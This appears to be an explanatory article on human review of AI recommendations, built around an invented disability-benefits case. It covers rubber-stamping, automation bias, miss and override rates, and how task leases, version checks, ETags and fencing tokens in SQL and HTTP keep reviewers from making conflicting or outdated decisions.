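# Human review of AI recommendations: task leases, version checks, second approvals and rubber-stamping

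## What happens when a person reviews an AI recommendation

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system proposes an outcome and a person has to approve it before anything happens. Doctors work this way with software that reads scans, as do benefits offices with software that assesses disability claims. Insurers also use this kind of review, as do social media companies when a classifier marks a post as harmful. Programmers use it with coding agents, AI systems that write and run software and stop for permission before, say, deleting a file. The arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), a statement to Congress by the chief scientist of its audit office, uses a definition from Singapore's regulators in which the person keeps full control and makes the final decision, and the AI provides only recommendations or input.

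Defenders of human review regard it as a real safeguard, while critics think it eventually becomes a rubber stamp. Much of the disagreement depends on who saw what and when, which is easiest to follow in a single case.

### One application, from form to letter

In this invented example, Karl Brandt, a 52-year-old warehouse worker, has injured his back and applies to a benefits agency for disability payments. The agency opens a case record, a database entry that holds his form, work history, medical reports and anything added later. A model processes the record and attaches a recommendation to refuse the application because the medical evidence does not show that Brandt is unable to do seated work. The recommendation has no effect yet, and the agency does not send Brandt a letter.

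The case joins the review queue, which consists of the cases waiting for a person's decision and the rules for assigning them. In this agency the oldest case comes first, and disability cases go only to staff with the right training. At 9:10 a reviewer, Anna Hallam, takes Brandt's case. Software engineers call this a "claim", but that word can also mean a request for benefits, so it is clearer to call Brandt's request an application.

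Hallam reads the file, some forty pages, and then either approves the recommendation or rejects it and decides otherwise. The model recommended refusing Brandt the benefit, so when Hallam approves at 9:31, she refuses it. Her choice is the decision, and only after she makes it does the system mark the application as refused and send Brandt a letter with the reasons and his right to appeal. An audit log, a running list of events that nobody can edit, records each step as it happens, with a time and a name: the recommendation, Hallam's claim, the opening of the file, her approval and the letter.

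The US Department of Veterans Affairs is heading for something close to this. According to Thomas, the department expects generative AI to take on parts of its disability work, including document intake and "preliminary adjudication". Robert Orifici, a department technology official, told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that a trained employee, not AI, decides every disability claim. But FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that Nikki Budzinski, a member of the subcommittee, pointed to the loss of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. The department had about 600,000 disability claims pending. Budzinski's worry is whether the employees who sign the decisions will have time to do more than sign, which Orifici's assurance does not address.

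### Checking before the decision or after it

Hallam reviews each recommendation before the letter goes out. The agency could instead send the model's refusals without review and have her check one in twenty at the end of the month. That would be cheaper and give her more time for each file. But *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes sampling as "inherently retrospective". The harm may already have happened when the reviewer finds an error, and errors outside the sample can go unnoticed. If the model wrongly refused Brandt, there would be only a one in twenty chance that Hallam checked his case, and even then he would wait weeks for a correction.

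Checking afterwards has its own use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person stops or changes a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and then retrain the model or redesign the work around it. Hallam, who sees one file at a time, would struggle to notice that the model refuses too many people with back injuries, but someone reviewing a month's worth of refusals would have a better chance.

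The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs several kinds of review side by side, though they cover the work of human examiners rather than AI. According to SSA's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026), the law requires it to check at least half of the favourable decisions in its main disability programmes before they take effect. SSA uses a predictive model to pick cases from among those most likely to be wrong. Refusals get only a discretionary "targeted denial review". Someone in Brandt's position in the US would therefore have no statutory pre-check to rely on, because the law requires one only where the government might pay out money by mistake. Even where a check is required, an office can still put an award into effect before the reviewers have finished, and a separate SSA instruction, *Improper Effectuation of an Allowance Determination before the Office of Quality Review*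 (2015), covers such cases.

### Four ways the review can fail

**Double work.** Suppose the queue doesn't show that Hallam has the case. At 9:15 her colleague Luis Pereira opens it too, and both read the same forty pages. If they agree, the agency has lost twenty minutes of one reviewer's time. If Hallam approves the refusal and Pereira rejects it, Brandt may get two contradictory letters. The usual remedy is a lease, which reserves the case for one reviewer for a limited time.

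**A lost update.** This time Pereira opens the record only to correct the date on which Brandt stopped working, and he saves the correction at 9:20. Hallam's screen still shows the copy she loaded at 9:10. When she saves at 9:31, the system writes her whole copy back into the database, and the old date replaces Pereira's correction. Neither of them made a mistake, and the system doesn't show them an error message.

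**A stale approval.** At 9:25 the hospital sends a specialist's report stating that Brandt cannot sit for more than twenty minutes, and a clerk adds it to the record. Hallam, still looking at the 9:10 copy, approves the refusal at 9:31. The record now contains both the report and the approval of a reviewer who never saw it. Anyone who opens the record later will assume that she considered the report and rejected it. If the model runs again on the new report and changes its recommendation to an award, a system that stores only "approved by Hallam" will attach her name to the opposite of what she approved. A version check refuses to save a decision if the record has changed since the reviewer opened it, which guards against both stale approvals and lost updates.

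Now suppose the specialist's report was in the file from the beginning, on page 31, but the model recommended refusal without taking it into account. Hallam opens the case, reads the model's summary, finds it plausible and rubber-stamps the recommendation. The refusal is wrong, even though she was the only reviewer on the case and nothing in the record changed while she had it.

Double work, lost updates and stale approvals are record-keeping failures that software can largely prevent. The database records who has the case open, which version that person read and which version is current, so the software can compare these and block the save if there is a conflict. It cannot prevent every failure, because some facts have not reached the database yet. If a hospital report is lying unopened in the mailroom, Hallam's approval is just as outdated, but a version check will not detect the problem.

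Rubber-stamping is a failure of judgment that leaves almost no trace in the record. The audit log has entries for the claim, the opened file, the approval and the letter. It would have the same entries if Hallam had read all forty pages of a different file and rightly refused the application. To tell the two cases apart, the software would need the correct answer to the application, and if the agency had that, it would not need Hallam's review. Timing gives some indication, since forty seconds is suspiciously short for forty pages. But some files are easy, and a reviewer who leaves a file open during a break appears thorough.

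### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without any check that could have changed the decision. Hallam may scroll through every page and still be rubber-stamping if nothing she might find there would change her answer, even when the recommendation is right. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, a law firm's note, makes a similar distinction between a reviewer who has the discretion to alter a decision and one who is "simply rubber-stamping" it. The EDPS considers a process equivalent, in effect, to an automated one when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations.

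People rubber-stamp for various reasons, some of them rational. A reviewer with a daily quota, or with a manager who dislikes overrides, may approve everything without trusting the model at all. Psychologists have paid most attention to a different cause, automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that people also discount information that contradicts the machine.

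Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when Hallam approves the mistaken refusal. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system did not flag. Suppose the agency's software also puts a warning on files with conflicting dates. Brandt's form and his employer's letter give different dates for when he stopped work, but no warning appears and Hallam does not compare them. The two kinds of error can easily overlap in a review queue. Hallam follows the wrong refusal partly because the summary leaves out page 31 and she assumes there was nothing to mention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) extends the distinction to language models that use code-scanning software to look for security flaws.

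*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment that measured how often people missed events when an automated aid gave no prompt and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students kept a simulated aircraft on target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though they knew that the instruments were always right and the aid was fallible.

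Asked afterwards, the students put the aid's reliability at about 81 per cent, when the true figure was 94. Low confidence in a machine evidently does little to stop people from following it. Students with the aid still handled more of the 100 events correctly than students without it (about 89 against 84), so it helped overall despite the bias that came with it. These rates come from students operating a joystick and should not be applied to caseworkers reviewing files at a desk.

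*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found similar benefits and harms in prescribing software, where correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent and incorrect support raised them by 86.6 per cent. Participants seemed more prone to errors of omission than of commission, but the difference was clear in only one of the three test conditions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, found automation bias in experts as well as novices.

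### Miss rate and override rate

The miss rate measures how well a reviewer catches wrong recommendations. It is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer approves. Organisations more often have the override rate, which is the share of all recommendations, right or wrong, that the reviewer rejects or changes. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose the model makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers, Hallam and Pereira, each review all of them separately.

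| | Wrong recommendations | Right recommendations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Hallam rejects | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Hallam approves | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Pereira rejects | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Pereira approves | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Hallam and Pereira both have an override rate of 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent, but Hallam's miss rate is 60 per cent and Pereira's is 95. If every rejection turns a refusal into an award or the reverse, Hallam leaves the agency with 70 wrong decisions (the 60 she missed and the 10 good recommendations she overturned), and Pereira leaves it with 140. The model alone would have produced 100, so Pereira's review is worse than none, which his override rate doesn't show. Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, a term from the psychology of perception for picking out real signals against a noisy background. In that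 field, a detector's hits mean little unless its false alarms are also counted, and the same is true of reviewers.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, according to the EDPS. That may reflect a good tool or officers who had stopped judging for themselves, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. It would help to know how often VioGén was wrong. If it was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the officers could in principle have caught every error, but if it was wrong in 20 per cent, they missed at least three quarters of the errors, because they overrode only 5 per cent of recommendations. When a system errs more often than its reviewers override it, the share of errors they miss is at least 1 − (override rate ÷ error rate).

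An agency can calculate the override rate from its audit log. To measure the miss rate, it needs to know which recommendations were wrong, which the log does not record. It can have someone decide a sample of cases again without seeing the model's answer. It can count successful appeals, but this leaves out errors that nobody appeals, and hardly anyone appeals against an award they should not have received. Or it can add seeded errors to the queue, which are cases with recommendations it knows to be wrong, and count how many of them reviewers approve.

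## Leases: giving each case to one reviewer for a limited time

A reviewer can catch a wrong recommendation only after the queue has given them the case. The queue should give each case to one person at a time so that two reviewers don't do the same work, but the two simplest ways to do this both fail.

### No claims, or claims that never end

In a queue without claims, Hallam and Pereira can both open Brandt's application. Having the software look for an unassigned case and then write the reviewer's name on it does not always prevent this. In *Task claim*, a thread on the forum of the workflow software Camunda, Jan described a program that searched for unassigned tasks, claimed the first one for the user and opened the form. Users reported that two of them were seeing the same task. Jan traced the problem to code that checks whether a task has an assignee and, if not, fills in the new name.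 When two users ask at almost the same moment, both checks find the task free because neither name is there yet.

The forum reply disputed the diagnosis, saying that Camunda's engine should accept only one of two simultaneous updates and raise an error for the other, so Jan's program might have been ignoring the error. Under either explanation, the problem starts between reading and writing. Craig Ringer, writing for the database company 2ndQuadrant, reported that most of the PostgreSQL work queues he had seen had bugs, many of them of this kind. He wrote that such code may work 99.95 per cent of the time and then fail on the day business surges.

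A permanent lock avoids the double booking, but it can leave a case stuck while its reviewer is away. FileHold's *Reserving tasks in a workflow* describes document software in which a reserved task disappears from everyone else's list until the review is complete. If Hallam reserves Brandt's application and then goes on leave for two weeks, nobody else can review it until somebody undoes the reservation by hand. When Label Studio (2024), a tool for labelling AI training data, introduced an adjustable time limit on reservations, the release notes also suggested it for projects that had stalled because people had reserved too many tasks.

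### The original lease

A lease expires on its own, so it cannot hold up a case for weeks. The term comes from *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), which dealt with a problem in sharing files. Workstations without disks fetched files from a central server and kept copies in memory to save time. A copy became out of date as soon as someone else changed the original. Checking with the server before every use avoided this problem but was slow.

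Gray and Cheriton's solution was the lease, a contract that gives its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period ...". A workstation that fetches a file also gets a lease on it, for example for ten seconds. Until the lease expires, the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server, because the server won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. A change therefore has to wait until every leaseholder approves it or the leases expire. If a workstation crashes and can't give its approval, the change is delayed by ten seconds at most.

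The lease is slightly shorter for the holder than for the server, because the message granting it takes time to arrive and the two clocks may disagree. Gray and Cheriton give the effective term as:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2 m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term the server grants, and t_c is the part the holder can safely use. The time a message spends travelling is m_prop, and the time a machine needs to process it is m_proc, which counts twice because one machine sends the message and another receives it. The allowance for the difference between the clocks is ε. If a request and its reply take 100 milliseconds, the one-way delay in the brackets is 50 milliseconds. If the clocks may also differ by 100 milliseconds, a ten-second lease gives the holder 9.85 usable seconds. A lease of a tenth of a second would give it none, and writers would still have to wait for the lease to expire. Gray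 and Cheriton therefore point out that granting no lease is better than granting a very short one.

They estimated the best lease length from a record of file use on V, an experimental operating system. For files that only one workstation used, a ten-second lease cut the number of checking messages to a tenth of what it was without leases. That reduced the server's total traffic by 27 per cent, leaving it only 4.5 per cent higher than it would have been with leases that never expired. Longer leases would have reduced traffic little further and made writers wait longer after a crash. The evidence is thin because the record came from a single workstation recompiling one program, and the figures for shared files came from a model. *Leases*, a review of the paper on the blog emptysqua.re, calls the evaluation too many steps removed from reality for a modern journal but credits the paper with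 introducing the idea.

### When the holder is a person

The ten-second figure does not apply to human reviewers, who need minutes to read a file. With a twenty-minute lease, a 50-millisecond network delay is negligible, and so is the load from a few hundred reviewers' renewal messages. Gray and Cheriton preferred longer leases mainly to reduce such messages. In a review queue, the lease length depends on how long people take to decide and how long an abandoned case can safely wait.

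A workstation can also consent to a change within milliseconds and discard its old copy, whereas Hallam would have to stop reading and answer a question. Reviewers rarely need to be interrupted for this, since Pereira can take the next case. But suppose a clerk wants to add the specialist's report at 9:25. Under Gray and Cheriton's rule, the clerk would have to wait for Hallam's consent or for her lease to end. This would prevent Hallam from unknowingly approving the refusal on an outdated file, but it might also keep an important medical report out of the record while a reviewer is at lunch. An agency can instead lease only the right to decide the case and let others keep adding to the file, but it then needs a separate check for approvals based on an outdated file.

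The most important difference is that Gray and Cheriton's workstations check for a valid lease each time they use their copy of a file, whereas Hallam does not. She will keep reading after her lease expires unless something on the screen stops her.

### Claiming a case in one step

To prevent the double booking that Jan's users saw, the database has to find a free case and assign it in a single operation. For this it needs a few extra fields on each case: its status, the name of the current holder and the time at which the lease ends. A simplified claim for Hallam might look like this in SQL, the language in which programs query databases:

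```
UPDATE cases
SET holder = 'Hallam',
    lease_until = now() + interval '20 minutes'
WHERE id = (
    SELECT id FROM cases
    WHERE status = 'open'
      AND (lease_until IS NULL OR lease_until < now())
    ORDER BY date_received
    FOR UPDATE SKIP LOCKED
    LIMIT 1)
RETURNING id, version;
```

The inner part finds the oldest undecided case that has no lease or an expired one. The outer part puts Hallam's name on that case and sets the lease to end in twenty minutes. The last line returns the case number and the version of the record she is about to read.

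"FOR UPDATE" locks the case's row in the database so that nobody else can change it during the operation. This row lock lasts for milliseconds, while the lease lasts for minutes. "SKIP LOCKED" makes the database pass over any row that someone else has locked and try the next one. Without it, Pereira's request would find the same oldest case as Hallam's, wait for Hallam's request to finish and possibly return no case. PgQueuer's *Row Locking & FOR UPDATE SKIP LOCKED*, part of the documentation of a job queue built on PostgreSQL, gives an example in which one worker locks jobs 1 and 2, and a second worker making the same request at the same time gets jobs 3 and 4.

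PostgreSQL's manual cautions that skipping locked rows gives "an inconsistent view of the data" and recommends it only for uses such as queues. Pereira does not need to see a case that Hallam is claiming. A manager counting the backlog needs to include that case, and should use an ordinary query, which reads rows whether or not they are locked.

A queue could also keep the row lock for the whole job, which Ringer recommends when the work consists of changes to the same database. If the program crashes, the database releases the lock and the job is free again. This suits programs that finish quickly, but a person reading forty pages would hold a database transaction open for twenty minutes, and a brief network fault could end the transaction. With a lease, the record shows who has the case, so the database can release the row lock as soon as the claim is complete.

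While Hallam works, her browser can renew the lease by sending a regular signal, called a heartbeat, that moves the end time forward. The database should accept the renewal only if she is still the named holder. Otherwise a delayed signal from her browser could take back a case that Pereira has since claimed. If her lease has lapsed but nobody else has taken the case, the system can safely give it back to her.

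The lease ends early if she decides the case or returns it to the queue. Otherwise it expires, and no program has to release the case at that moment, because the next reviewer's request checks whether the end time has passed. An expired case should keep its original place in line. The simplified query that PgQueuer publishes fills each batch with new jobs first and adds abandoned ones only if there is room. With that order, an agency with a permanent backlog could leave Brandt's application waiting indefinitely, so the example above sorts only by date received.

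Only the server's clock should decide when a lease has ended. Gray and Cheriton note that if the server's clock runs fast or a holder's clock runs slow, two parties can both believe they have the right to the same file. Under this rule, a wrong clock on Hallam's computer can at worst show her the wrong time remaining.

### Time limits in existing systems

Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs such as labelling pictures, had the best-known time limit on human tasks. The customer set the number of seconds a worker had for each assignment. According to *CreateHITType*, part of the documentation from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, an assignment not finished in time counted as abandoned and became available to others. AWS's *HIT attributes* advised customers to allow enough time for a worker who had difficulties, but warned that an assignment with too long a limit could be "orphaned"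 until the time ran out. Amazon announced that it would close the marketplace permanently on 30 September 2026. Augmented AI, Amazon's service for human review of model output, stopped taking new customers on 30 July, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*.

Amazon's queue for software jobs, SQS, also uses leases. When one program picks up a job, SQS hides it from the others for a set time, called the "visibility timeout". AWS's *ChangeMessageVisibility* gives a default of 30 seconds and a maximum of 12 hours. For work of unpredictable length, AWS's *Processing messages in a timely manner in Amazon SQS* recommends starting with two minutes and extending the timeout by two minutes every minute while the program is still working. Renewals don't reset the 12-hour maximum, so a program that keeps renewing without making progress eventually loses the job.

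Leases generally last much longer in tools for people. In Label Studio, reservations last 1,440 minutes (a full day) by default, which is also the maximum, according to HumanSignal's current documentation, *Project settings*. Labelbox, a competing product, reserves five items at a time for each person and releases them after four idle hours, a period that administrators can set anywhere from 1 to 24 hours. The web publishing system MODX has a shorter limit, with page locks that last six minutes if the person editing is inactive, according to MODX's *lock_ttl*.

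| System | Holder | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon SQS | Program | 30 seconds by default, 12 hours at most |
| MODX | Person editing a web page | 6 minutes of inactivity by default |
| Labelbox | Person labelling data | 4 idle hours by default, 24 at most |
| Label Studio | Person labelling data | 24 hours by default, also the maximum |

A day's delay probably matters little when a company is labelling pictures to train a model. It would matter more for a post that threatens violence, or for a programmer whose coding agent has stopped to ask permission. Labelbox's practice of reserving five items would also work badly for a benefits agency. Brandt's application could be the fifth in Hallam's batch, and Pereira could not take it while Hallam worked through the other four.

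### Choosing the length

HumanSignal advises setting the limit a little above the longest time a task should take. In its example, each item needs labels from two people and the work takes them 15 minutes, but their reservations last only 10. After 10 minutes a third person can start on the same item, so the project pays for three labels instead of two.

An agency can estimate how often this will happen if it makes an assumption about how review times vary. Suppose review times average six minutes and follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. The share of reviews that outlast a lease of L minutes is then e^(−L/6), which is 19 per cent for a ten-minute lease.

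The table compares three lease lengths for 1,000 cases, assuming that reviewers lose all their reading progress on a case when its lease runs out, and that they abandon 20 of the cases as soon as they open them.

| Lease | Reviews that outlast it | Reading time lost | Total delay to 20 abandoned cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 19% | 31 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 20 minutes | 3.6% | 12 hours | 6.7 hours |
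| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 3.4 hours | 10 hours |

Lengthening the lease from ten minutes to thirty saves about 28 hours of staff time and adds less than seven hours of waiting, spread over 20 applicants. For disability claims, which already take weeks, the longer lease is clearly better. If the cases were threats of violence, twenty extra minutes might be too long, and the agency might keep the shorter lease and accept the lost reading time.

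The exponential distribution is a convenient assumption but not very realistic, because it makes the shortest reviews the most common. That is unlikely for a forty-page file unless the reviewers are rubber-stamping. An agency would do better to use the review times in its own audit log. But if the current lease cuts off long reviews, the log will contain few of them, and the agency will overestimate the share of reviews that can be finished within the lease.

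Averages also hide differences between cases. Hallam spent 21 minutes on Brandt's file. If files like his took 21 minutes on average, a 30-minute lease would cut off 24 per cent of their reviews, by the same formula. The agency could give longer leases to thicker files. Gray and Cheriton similarly suggested that a server could choose a different term for each file and each workstation.

Renewal removes most of the trade-off. Suppose each lease lasts three minutes and Hallam's browser renews it every minute, as long as she has scrolled, typed or clicked in the last five. She can then spend an hour on a difficult file without losing it, even if a single renewal signal is lost. If she walks away, the renewals stop within five minutes and the lease expires at most three minutes later, so an abandoned case waits at most eight minutes, compared with thirty under the fixed lease.

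The agency no longer has to guess how long a review takes, but it must still estimate how long a reviewer might work without any activity on the screen. Five minutes may be too short for someone reading a dense medical report or phoning the hospital, so the screen should offer a button to keep the case. Renewing the lease just because the page is open would be worse, since a browser tab left open overnight would hold Brandt's application until morning. Gray and Cheriton warned of a similar problem, in which a workstation that renews its leases in advance keeps renewing them while idle. A cap on the total time, as in SQS, guards against situations that activity checks miss.

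### Side effects on reviewers

A lease is meant to share out the work, but its time limit can also change how people do it. If Hallam sees a clock counting down from ten minutes, she may assume the agency thinks ten minutes is enough for the file, and skip page 31. Mechanical Turk's workers seem to have read time limits in a similar way. AWS advised against long ones partly because workers might decide that the job was too much work for the pay. The risk of losing unfinished work adds to the pressure. Labelbox warns that people who pause past their time limit may lose whatever they have not submitted. Saving drafts automatically would remove one reason to rush, and if the lease renews in the background, the system doesn't need to show a countdown.

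A fixed lease without renewal also interrupts slow reviews while letting quick ones finish. Suppose Hallam reads Brandt's file carefully and runs out of time, and a colleague takes over the case and approves the refusal after two minutes. The agency's decision then comes from the reviewer who read the file less closely. This will happen most often with difficult files, which most need careful reading.

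Reviewers may also use claims to pick easy cases. HumanSignal describes people who move through the queue looking for the easiest tasks and leave the others reserved, until some of their colleagues have nothing to work on. Label Studio can release a case as soon as someone skips it, which solves the blockage but does not stop reviewers from picking easy cases. If Pereira can skip Brandt's forty pages without giving a reason, the thick files will end up with the most conscientious reviewer, who will then look slow in the statistics. Label Studio can require a comment for each skip, and an agency could also count skips per reviewer.

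When several leases on one case expire in a row, the case itself is probably unusual. If review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of six minutes and each lease lasts 20 minutes, three ordinary reviews would all run over by chance only about once in 22,000 cases. More likely, the file is unusually hard or a document in it will not open. Without a special rule, the case would go back to the front of the line and take up another 20 minutes of a fourth reviewer's time.

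To deal with this, SQS can move a job that has failed several times to a separate "dead-letter queue" for someone to examine, as AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* explains. Twilio's call-centre software can send a task to a different queue after a single reservation times out. For Brandt's application, the agency could count expired leases and, after the second or third, pass the case and any notes from earlier reviewers to a senior reviewer with no time limit. It should count only leases that ran out during active work, or an afternoon of network trouble will send the senior reviewer many easy cases.

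### Approving after the lease has expired

The hardest part of any system that marks jobs as claimed, as Ringer pointed out, is making certain that the first worker is not still trying to finish a job before giving it to someone else. A lease uses a time limit instead. When it expires, the database can show that Hallam's time is up, but not that she has stopped working.

Suppose the agency uses fixed 20-minute leases. Hallam claims Brandt's case at 9:10, and her lease runs out at 9:30, while she is on the last page. A few seconds later, Pereira asks for his next case and gets Brandt's. Hallam's screen still shows the file and a working "approve" button, and she presses it at 9:31, unaware that her lease has expired. Unless the system checks her approval when it arrives and rejects it, the refusal letter will go out while Pereira is still reading page one.

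## Version checks: refusing decisions based on an outdated record

At 9:31 Pereira has barely started reading, so Hallam's late approval mostly wastes his time. A later approval can do more damage, because Pereira may already have decided the case on better evidence. Suppose Hallam reaches the last page of Brandt's file at 9:29, takes a phone call and returns to the file at 9:50.

### A lost update, minute by minute

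| Time | Event | Version of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 9:10 | Hallam claims the case, and her screen loads the file with a recommendation to refuse | 7 |
| 9:25 | A clerk adds the specialist's report | 8 |
| 9:26 | The model runs again and now recommends an award | 9 |
| 9:30 | Hallam's lease expires and Pereira claims the case | 9 |
| 9:46 | Pereira approves the award | 10 |
| 9:50 | Hallam presses "approve" on her 9:10 screen | ? |

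The version is a number in the case record that goes up by one with every change. If the system ignores it when Hallam saves at 9:50, Hallam's 9:10 copy replaces the whole record. Pereira's award becomes a refusal, the specialist's report may drop out of the file, and Brandt gets an award letter followed by a refusal. In a tutorial for developers who use Atlassian's software, Zakharchenko gives a milder example with a shared checklist. Zoe opens the list in the morning, Marcus ticks two items later, and then Zoe saves her old copy. Both see a success message, even though Zoe's save has erased Marcus's ticks.

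Now suppose the system checks the version. Hallam's screen received version number 7 with the file and sends it back with her decision. The record is now at version 10, so the system refuses her save and tells her that the file has changed since 9:10. Pereira's award stands. The check would also have stopped her at 9:28, when she still held the lease but the specialist's report was already in the file.

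Claiming a task or renewing its lease should not change the record's version. Otherwise, a browser that renewed the lease every minute would make the reviewer's own copy out of date.

### Read, validate, write

Database engineers call this approach optimistic concurrency control. Kung and Robinson proposed it in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981) as an alternative to locks, which most databases then relied on. They argued that a lock may be necessary only in the worst case. For example, if two programs repeatedly pick records at random from a database of n records, they need a lock about once in every n transactions, but a locking system makes them take one every time.

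Their method lets every transaction run without locks and checks for conflicts at the end. In the read phase, a transaction reads what it needs and makes its changes on private copies. In the validation phase, the system checks whether any transaction that finished in the meantime changed something this one had read. If none did, the system copies the changes into the database in the write phase. Otherwise it discards them and the transaction starts again. In the simplest form, validation and writing happen in one uninterruptible step, so no other transaction can change the data between them.

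Hallam's review has the same three phases, but her read phase takes 21 minutes and the other two take milliseconds. Conflicts are still likely to be rare. If a new document or correction reaches an open case once every 20 working days on average, a change will interrupt about two reviews in 1,000. A locking system would lock the file 1,000 times to prevent those two conflicts, and in both cases the clerk would have to wait to make the change. The balance is different if something arrives every hour, because about 30 per cent of reviews would then end in a refused save.

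AWS's *Best practices for handling concurrent updates in DynamoDB*, a guide to Amazon's cloud database, recommends optimistic checks when conflicts are infrequent and retrying takes little work. It recommends a lock with a lease for long tasks that take a lot of work to repeat. Conflicts are rare in human review, but starting again could mean rereading forty pages. An agency can reduce that work by showing the reviewer only what has changed. Hallam would then need to read the specialist's report and reconsider her decision, which might take five minutes.

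A decision on a frequently updated case could fail the check repeatedly. Kung and Robinson call this starvation, and their remedy is to let the failing transaction run once while all others wait. They lock the entire database to do this, but a benefits agency would only need to block changes to one file until the reviewer has finished, perhaps starting after the second refused save.

### The check in SQL

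The version check adds one condition to the command that saves the decision:

```
UPDATE cases
SET decision = 'refused',
    decided_by = 'Hallam',
    status = 'decided',
    version = version + 1
WHERE id = 4172
  AND version = 7;
```

The database looks for a row with Brandt's case number and version 7. If it finds one, it records the refusal, raises the version to 8 and reports that it changed one row. At 9:50 the row is at version 10, so the database finds no match and reports that it changed zero rows. This means someone has changed or deleted the case since Hallam loaded it.

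A database does not raise an error when an update changes zero rows, so the program has to check the count. If it doesn't, Hallam will see a success message for a decision that the system never recorded.

The comparison and the write also have to be a single command. A program that reads the version, sees that it is 7 and then saves with a separate command has the same flaw as the task list on the Camunda forum, where two people could both find a task free. With a single command, if two reviewers press "approve" at the same instant, only one succeeds, because the row is already at version 8 when the second command runs.

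Some systems add a new row for each change and never overwrite the old ones. rotorsoft's *Concurrency model*, the documentation of one such framework, describes how two programs can both read version 7, pass the version check and try to add version 8. The database blocks the second addition because it does not allow duplicate version numbers, but it reports a duplicate entry rather than a version conflict. A program that handles only version conflicts would lose the change, so the framework converts the duplicate-entry error into a version conflict.

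### The same check on the web

Hallam's browser reaches the database through a web server, and HTTP, the protocol that connects the two, has its own version check. Under the current standard, the IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, a server can attach an ETag (short for entity tag) to whatever it sends. The tag is a label for that exact version, such as "v7". The browser returns the label when it saves:

```
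PUT /cases/4172
If-Match: "v7"
```

If the current tag is no longer "v7", the server must not carry out the request and normally answers with status 412, "Precondition Failed".

The standard also allows a date of last change instead of a tag, but treats tags as more accurate. Zakharchenko prefers a timestamp, arguing that people can more easily manipulate or mismanage a number. The number seems safer for a review queue, because the command above raises it by one every time. Two saves in the same millisecond can get the same timestamp, and a server's clock can jump backwards.

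An ETag applies to only one web address. If Hallam reads the file at one address and her "approve" button sends the decision to another, the server compares her tag with the one for the second address. *Semantic Validators for HTTP* (Jurkovikj, 2026) proposes a second kind of tag that would cover the same underlying record at several addresses. The proposal is an early draft, and servers that don't recognise the new tag may ignore it. For now, an agency can include the version number in the decision and have the database compare it with the current one.

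The check also has to be compulsory. The programming guidelines of Infusionsoft, a maker of sales software, recommend that servers accept a save without a tag and let it replace whatever was there. Under that rule, an old program that never sends tags could overwrite Pereira's award. The Welsh health service has a stricter rule, which is better for decisions about people's benefits. GIG Cymru's *Concurrency control* requires servers to reject saves without a tag with status 428, "Precondition Required". *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) introduced that code mainly to prevent lost updates.

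### Fencing tokens

A version check does not always stop a reviewer whose lease has expired. Suppose the specialist's report never arrives and nothing else changes in Brandt's file. Hallam's lease expires, and Pereira claims the case at 9:30. Hallam approves the refusal at 9:31, and her save succeeds because the record is still at version 7. Pereira spends another twenty minutes reading the file, and then the database rejects his save because Hallam's changed the version.

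Even if Hallam's browser checks the lease just before it saves, the save could arrive after the lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016), in a critique of a locking method for the Redis database, explains that a program can pause at any moment, including between the check and the write, and that the network can delay the write itself. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which packets were stuck in the network for about 90 seconds.

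Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that rises every time a client obtains the lease. In the example, client 1 gets the lease with token 33, then pauses until the lease expires. Client 2 gets the lease with token 34 and saves its work. When client 1 resumes and tries to save with token 33, the storage system rejects the request because it has already processed token 34. The storage system has to compare the tokens because a paused program cannot detect that its lease has expired. Hazelcast, a distributed data platform, has a lock that issues such tokens.

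In a review queue, the token can be a claim number in the case record. Each new claim raises the number by one. The application sends it to the reviewer's screen and adds another condition to the save command, such as "AND claim_number = 33". This is stricter than Kleppmann's example, in which the storage system compares a token only with those from earlier writes. Under that rule, Hallam's save at 9:31 would still go through because Pereira has not saved anything yet. With the claim number in the same row as the case, the database can reject Hallam's save as soon as Pereira takes over.

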